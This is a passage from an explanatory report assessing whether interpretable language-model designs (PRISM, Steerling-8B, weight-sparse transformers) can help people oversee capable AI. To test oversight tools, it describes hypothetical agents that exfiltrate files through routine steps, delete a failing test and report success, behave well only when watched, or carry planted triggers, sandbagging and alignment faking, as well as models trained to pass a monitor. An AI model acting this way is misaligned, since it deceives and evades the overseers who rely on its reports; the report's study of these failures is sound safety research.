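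Switching prototypes off had mostly small effects. One prototype in a late layer responds to words such as "women" and "girls". Blocking its output lowered the probability of "women" from 3.2% to 2.7% in one sentence, a relative fall of 16.6% and the largest fall in five test sentences. In two of the other four, the probability rose slightly. Blocking a prototype for New Zealand had a stronger effect, with an average fall of about 10%. Edits this weak would not reliably remove a concept from the model's output, though Yordanov and colleagues call them "highly surgical" because the rest of the text remained about as predictable as before.

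They also warn against trusting the prototypes' labels too much. Ley and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training prototypes that stay close to real examples inside the encoder's layers. An auditor could then check which earlier prototypes activated the ones at the output. Ley and colleagues have not yet built such a model.

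## Judge whether the design could support oversight of capable systems

A PRISM explanation covers one token, and an image model's explanation covers one label. Some capable models work on their own for hours on tasks such as writing and running software. No single token shows whether such a model is behaving well, so its overseer has to follow long plans, work out the model's goals, predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and notice if it behaves better when someone is watching.

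### Where stored cases help and where they don't

PRISM explains each token separately, with 32 active prototypes per token, so a plan of 5,000 tokens comes with 160,000 prototype contributions. Adding them up by passage shortens the list, but the totals mostly show the passage's topic and phrasing. Suppose an agent copies confidential files to an outside server in ten steps, each of them a routine command. Each step could match prototypes for routine commands, and nothing in PRISM's training requires a prototype to represent the harmful combination.

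Goals are even harder to detect, because they show only in what a model does across many situations. Two agents might write the same helpful sentence, one to help and the other to gain trust that it will later abuse. If their hidden states are similar, their active prototypes will be too. More than half of the prototypes in the largest PRISM model represent word forms or grammar, so there is little reason to expect one that represents a lasting goal. An overseer could compare the active prototypes in situations where two suspected goals would lead to different actions, but this would help only if the model's actual goal was one of the two.

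Case-based models are more useful in unfamiliar situations, because a low similarity score for even the closest case is a warning. In PRISM, a large residual can also be a warning, because it means the model is relying on information the prototypes do not capture, as Ley and colleagues point out. An overseer could send those outputs to a person for review. The warning fails if the encoder places a new situation close to an old one, as image encoders did when invisible noise raised a prototype's score in the wrong part of the image.

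Some models behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviour, cites models that researchers built to misbehave only when they meet a secret trigger, to pretend to go along with their training, or to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities. Explanations collected during testing would show only the prototypes behind the good behaviour. Reviewing the whole prototype list has the advantage of not depending on seeing the model misbehave. But a hidden behaviour need not have its own prototype, and a review would have missed the trigger planted in the PIP-Nets described earlier.

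### Why were those prototypes active?

In PRISM, a prototype's activation depends only on the final hidden state. If two different computations in the earlier layers end in the same hidden state, they activate the same prototypes to the same degree, and the overseer sees the same passages.

Suppose a coding agent reports that its software "passed" every test, and the main active prototype represents reports of successful tests. In one run, the agent read the log and found no failures. In another, it deleted the failing test. The two hidden states would probably differ, but both runs lead to the word "passed", so both could activate that prototype. The overseer would then learn only that the model was reporting success, which was already clear from the report.

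To find out why the prototype was active, an overseer has to change the input or the encoder's earlier layers and see how the prototype responds. They could add a failure to the log and check whether the prototype switches off, or alter the earlier layers one at a time. The prototype gives them something to measure, but they still have to run the experiment. Placing prototypes in earlier layers too, as Ley and colleagues propose, would give them more to measure, but they would still need to find out how the layers below each prototype made it active.

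### Steerling-8B: named concepts at a larger scale

The largest model with a comparable built-in explanation is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its explanations use concepts rather than prototypes. They list named topics, such as "Risk and Danger", and the vector for a topic need not be close to any real passage. The model is therefore evidence about whether explanations built into the output step can scale, and only indirectly about prototypes. All the results come from Guide Labs.

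Guide Labs' June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes where the names come from. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and a program grouped the 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the main training text with those concepts. Steerling-8B also learns 101,196 "unknown" concepts on its own, which have no human labels.

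The concept layer sits between the encoder and the output layer. It splits the hidden state z into three parts:

z = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of the vectors for the known concepts, u is the same sum for the unknown ones, and r is the residual. The model splits each token's score exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the residual, as PRISM does with prototypes. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to a token.

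Training adds three penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions. The first applies when the layer misses a labelled concept or detects one that is absent. The second pushes the unknown concepts to capture information that the known ones miss, and the third penalizes overlap in the information the two groups carry.

The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble what it has written. In February, Guide Labs described these as the data that drove the output. The June report claims only that the passages are similar, and says it does not estimate whether they influenced the model. It also says the similarity should come from the model's own representations, but a different model encoded the stored passages, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's representations to match. In an example from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a sentence about proving that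 the square root of 2 is irrational retrieves a lesson on disproof by counterexample. The two are related, but the match gives no reason to think the model learned the proof from that lesson.

### What improves with scale

Guide Labs trained a series of smaller models with the concept layer and measured four properties. All four improved with more training compute, both in models that write one token at a time and in models that fill in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. The company then used the smaller models to forecast Steerling-8B's results.

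| Measure | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Does the layer detect labelled concepts in new text? | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Do known and unknown concepts carry separate information? | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | How much of a token's score comes from concepts and not the residual? | 91.9% | 87.6% |
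| Concept alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | Do the tokens a concept favours fit its name? | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The fitted curves explain only 50% to 73% of the variation between models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) raised this to between 62% and 94% by treating model size and data quantity separately. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating the two groups, and more data brought the favoured tokens closer to the names.

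Guide Labs concludes that its models become easier for humans to understand as they grow. Its measures don't support that conclusion, because none of them tests whether a person can predict what the model will do. The company's human study tested only the concepts' word lists and names. People read lists of words typical of a concept and, in 55% of responses, judged that the list formed a recognisable idea. Other raters gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for human-written names. The automatic names therefore describe the word lists reasonably well, but the study doesn't show what else a concept's vector may contain.

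The 87.6% figure can also mislead because it includes the unknown concepts, which no one has named, and adds up the sizes of the contributions while ignoring their signs. In a hypothetical case where the known concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 4.5, and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 9.5 out of 10.5, or about 90%. Yet the concepts together supply only 0.5 of the final 1.5 points, and the residual supplies the rest.

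When Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model, scores on several standard tests changed only slightly. Small models trained without a residual did clearly worse, scoring about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 36% for models trained with one, so the company kept the residual.

More training does not guarantee improvement either. The overlap between known and unknown concepts stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes the rise to its training schedule, and a further 150 billion tokens of training with a changed recipe partly reversed it.

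### What the concept layer costs

According to the June report, the concept layer makes predictions slightly worse, by an amount that stays the same as models scale up. This may well be right, but it is an extrapolation from much smaller training runs. The largest models without the layer used about 1/760 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs reports no ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. Steerling-8B's prediction loss was also somewhat worse than forecast, at 2.72 instead of 2.61.

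Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests, better than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), which each used about twice as much computation in training. But LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked tokens as Steerling-8B does, also used about twice as much and scores 61.8%. OLMo 2 7B used about four times as much and scores 67.3%.

These models are all small and far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Steerling-8B solves only 8.5% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval test, so it cannot carry out the long tasks that make oversight difficult. Guide Labs suggests that the same design could let people inspect and correct an agent's decisions while it works, but has not yet reported results that test this.

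### Could the concepts be decoration?

In *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected to the February release, arguing that training a model's internal activations to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. In the post, simulus calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to monitor it. A model trained this way may learn to pass the tool's checks while making its decisions through computations the tool doesn't detect.

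The best reply to the objection is that the output layer adds up the concepts' contributions to get each token's score, so the concept layer is part of the model's computation and not a separate monitor. If someone removes a contribution of 2 points and leaves everything else alone, the score falls by exactly 2 points. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that the concept vectors have no effect.

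A narrower form of the problem remains, which Guide Labs acknowledges and calls concept leakage. A vector labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution to an answer would then be measured correctly, but the label would leave out part of the reason for it. The information that decides an answer could also pass through the unknown concepts or the residual while a plausible named concept contributes a little.

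Guide Labs' own interventions give mixed evidence. To steer the model towards a concept, the company adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in the encoder's later layers as the model writes. Another language model then rates the text from 0 to 2, separately for how clearly the concept appears and for writing quality. The table shows the average ratings over 72 random concepts, along with a combined score (the harmonic mean) that is low if either rating is low.

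| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, steering brought out the concepts but damaged the writing, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. One objective rewarded it for activating the added concept, and another for using words typical of that concept. The scores improved, though asking for the concept in the prompt still worked about as well. The improvement is weak evidence against the objection, because the training partly taught the model to pass this kind of test.

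A better test would ask whether a named concept carries a particular decision:

1. Choose concepts that the steering training did not cover, or use a copy of the model from before that training.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one fact the concept should represent. In one prompt, for example, a patient with an infection is allergic to penicillin, and in the other the patient has no allergies. Keep the pairs for which the model recommends different drugs.
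3. Give the model the allergy prompt, but set the contribution of the concept "drug allergy" to its value from the other prompt at every token. Hold the unknown concepts and the residual fixed. If the program recalculates the residual as z − k − u, it puts back exactly what the edit removed.
4. Check whether the recommendation changes to the one for a patient without allergies. Make an equally large change to an unrelated concept for comparison.

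If the recommendation changes only when the tester edits the allergy concept, the recommendation depends on that concept. If it stays the same after the edit, the allergy information reaches the output by another route, and the displayed concept was at most part of the reason. Repeating the test for many concepts would show how often overseers can trust the labels. Even with a good result, the test would cover only the step from concepts to output, so the overseer would still not know why the encoder activated the concept.

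### Weight-sparse transformers explain more of a much smaller model

OpenAI has tried a different kind of built-in interpretability that does cover the encoder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each part of the network then connects to only a few others, which makes it feasible to trace a computation from start to finish.

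The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects an opening mark, another records its type, and a later layer copies the type to where the text ends.

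Gao and colleagues tested the circuits by freezing parts of the model at their average values. The model could still do the task when everything outside a circuit was frozen, but it did much worse when only the circuit was frozen. One circuit decides how many closing brackets a list needs by averaging over all the text so far, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Overseers need this kind of insight, because knowing how the model worked let the researchers predict a failure before anyone had seen it.

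| | PRISM | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest size | 1.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters |
| Reported cost | Training 2.7% slower, predictions somewhat worse | Predictions slightly worse | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of equally capable ordinary models |
| What it explains | The output step | The output step | The whole computation, for simple tasks |

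Gao and colleagues expect that such models will probably never match the leading ones. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that the method takes far more compute than ordinary training and is hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

Even at that size, most of the network remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule describing when each weight matters, though not what it does, then tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another group's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

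No approach yet both explains the encoder and scales to large models. PRISM and Steerling-8B need little enough compute to scale but leave the encoder unexplained, while weight-sparse models make the encoder easier to understand but need too much compute to be built at large sizes. Gao and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, training a sparse model to imitate a large ordinary model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. In early trials, they linked small sparse and ordinary models in this way. Changing the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the ordinary model wrote.

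### Hide a fault and see whether auditors find it

An auditing game is the most direct way to test whether an explanation helps oversight. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. According to *AuditBench*, three of four teams succeeded in an earlier game, in which the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward signal. These games need skilled people, who cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. *AuditBench* extends this approach to many planted behaviours and includes models trained to conceal them, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models.

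No case-based model appears to have been through such an audit, so there is no direct evidence that prototypes help anyone find a hidden fault in a language model. The closest evidence is the planted trigger in PIP-Net, which points to a weakness.

A suitable experiment would plant the same faults in a PRISM model and an ordinary model trained on the same text. Some auditors would get the PRISM model with its prototypes, some would get it without them, and the rest would get the ordinary model with the best post-hoc tools. The experiment should include models without planted faults, to measure false alarms, and faults that appear only after a trigger or only outside tests, which ordinary testing is most likely to miss. Four teams are too few to compare tools, so AI agents would have to do most of the auditing, with some human teams to check that the results carry over to people.

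### Narrower uses

Case-based models may be more useful as tools around a capable system than as the system itself.

Prototypes are much better suited to screening a model's outputs than to generating text, because a classifier that decides whether a text is harmful chooses from a short list of labels. When it flags a text, it can show a reviewer the most similar earlier violations, and the reviewer can reject a poor match. Texts that resemble no stored example can go straight to a reviewer. A classifier can also be small, so a modest loss of accuracy or speed matters less. The main danger is that users, or the model under supervision, will look for harmful wording that the encoder places close to harmless examples. Developers should test the classifier against people who are trying to do this, as well as on ordinary text.

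**Reward models.** A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A case-based reward model could show which previously rated answers a high score is based on. If these were all long, a developer might discover that the reward model gives long answers higher scores. But training would also push the language model towards anything close to a good answer in latent space, whether or not a person would see the resemblance. Guide Labs proposes rewarding models for the concepts they use to reach a decision. The LessWrong objection would apply more strongly there, because the model would be rewarded directly for displaying the right concepts. Developers who try this should keep a check that is not used in training.

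**Tracing bad behaviour to training data.** Guide Labs shows passages from Steerling-8B's training text that match outputs about weapons and self-harm. Such a search narrows 11 billion passages to a few that a person can read. To confirm that those passages caused the behaviour, overseers would still need to remove them, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes. PRISM's attributions need the same test. Ley and colleagues' prototype method comes closer to measuring influence, but they have demonstrated it only on much smaller models.

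**Blocking a known kind of output.** Guide Labs also used Steerling-8B's concepts to prevent harmful answers. On a set of prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, the share that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. The method suppresses the concepts behind harmful answers and can also copy in the pattern of concepts from the reply "I cannot help with that". Copying that pattern would presumably make the model refuse some harmless requests too, so the result needs a matching figure for how often the model refuses ordinary prompts. The company says it has only begun to stress-test the method. For now, it could serve as one of several safeguards, which developers could apply quickly while they look for the cause of the harmful answers.
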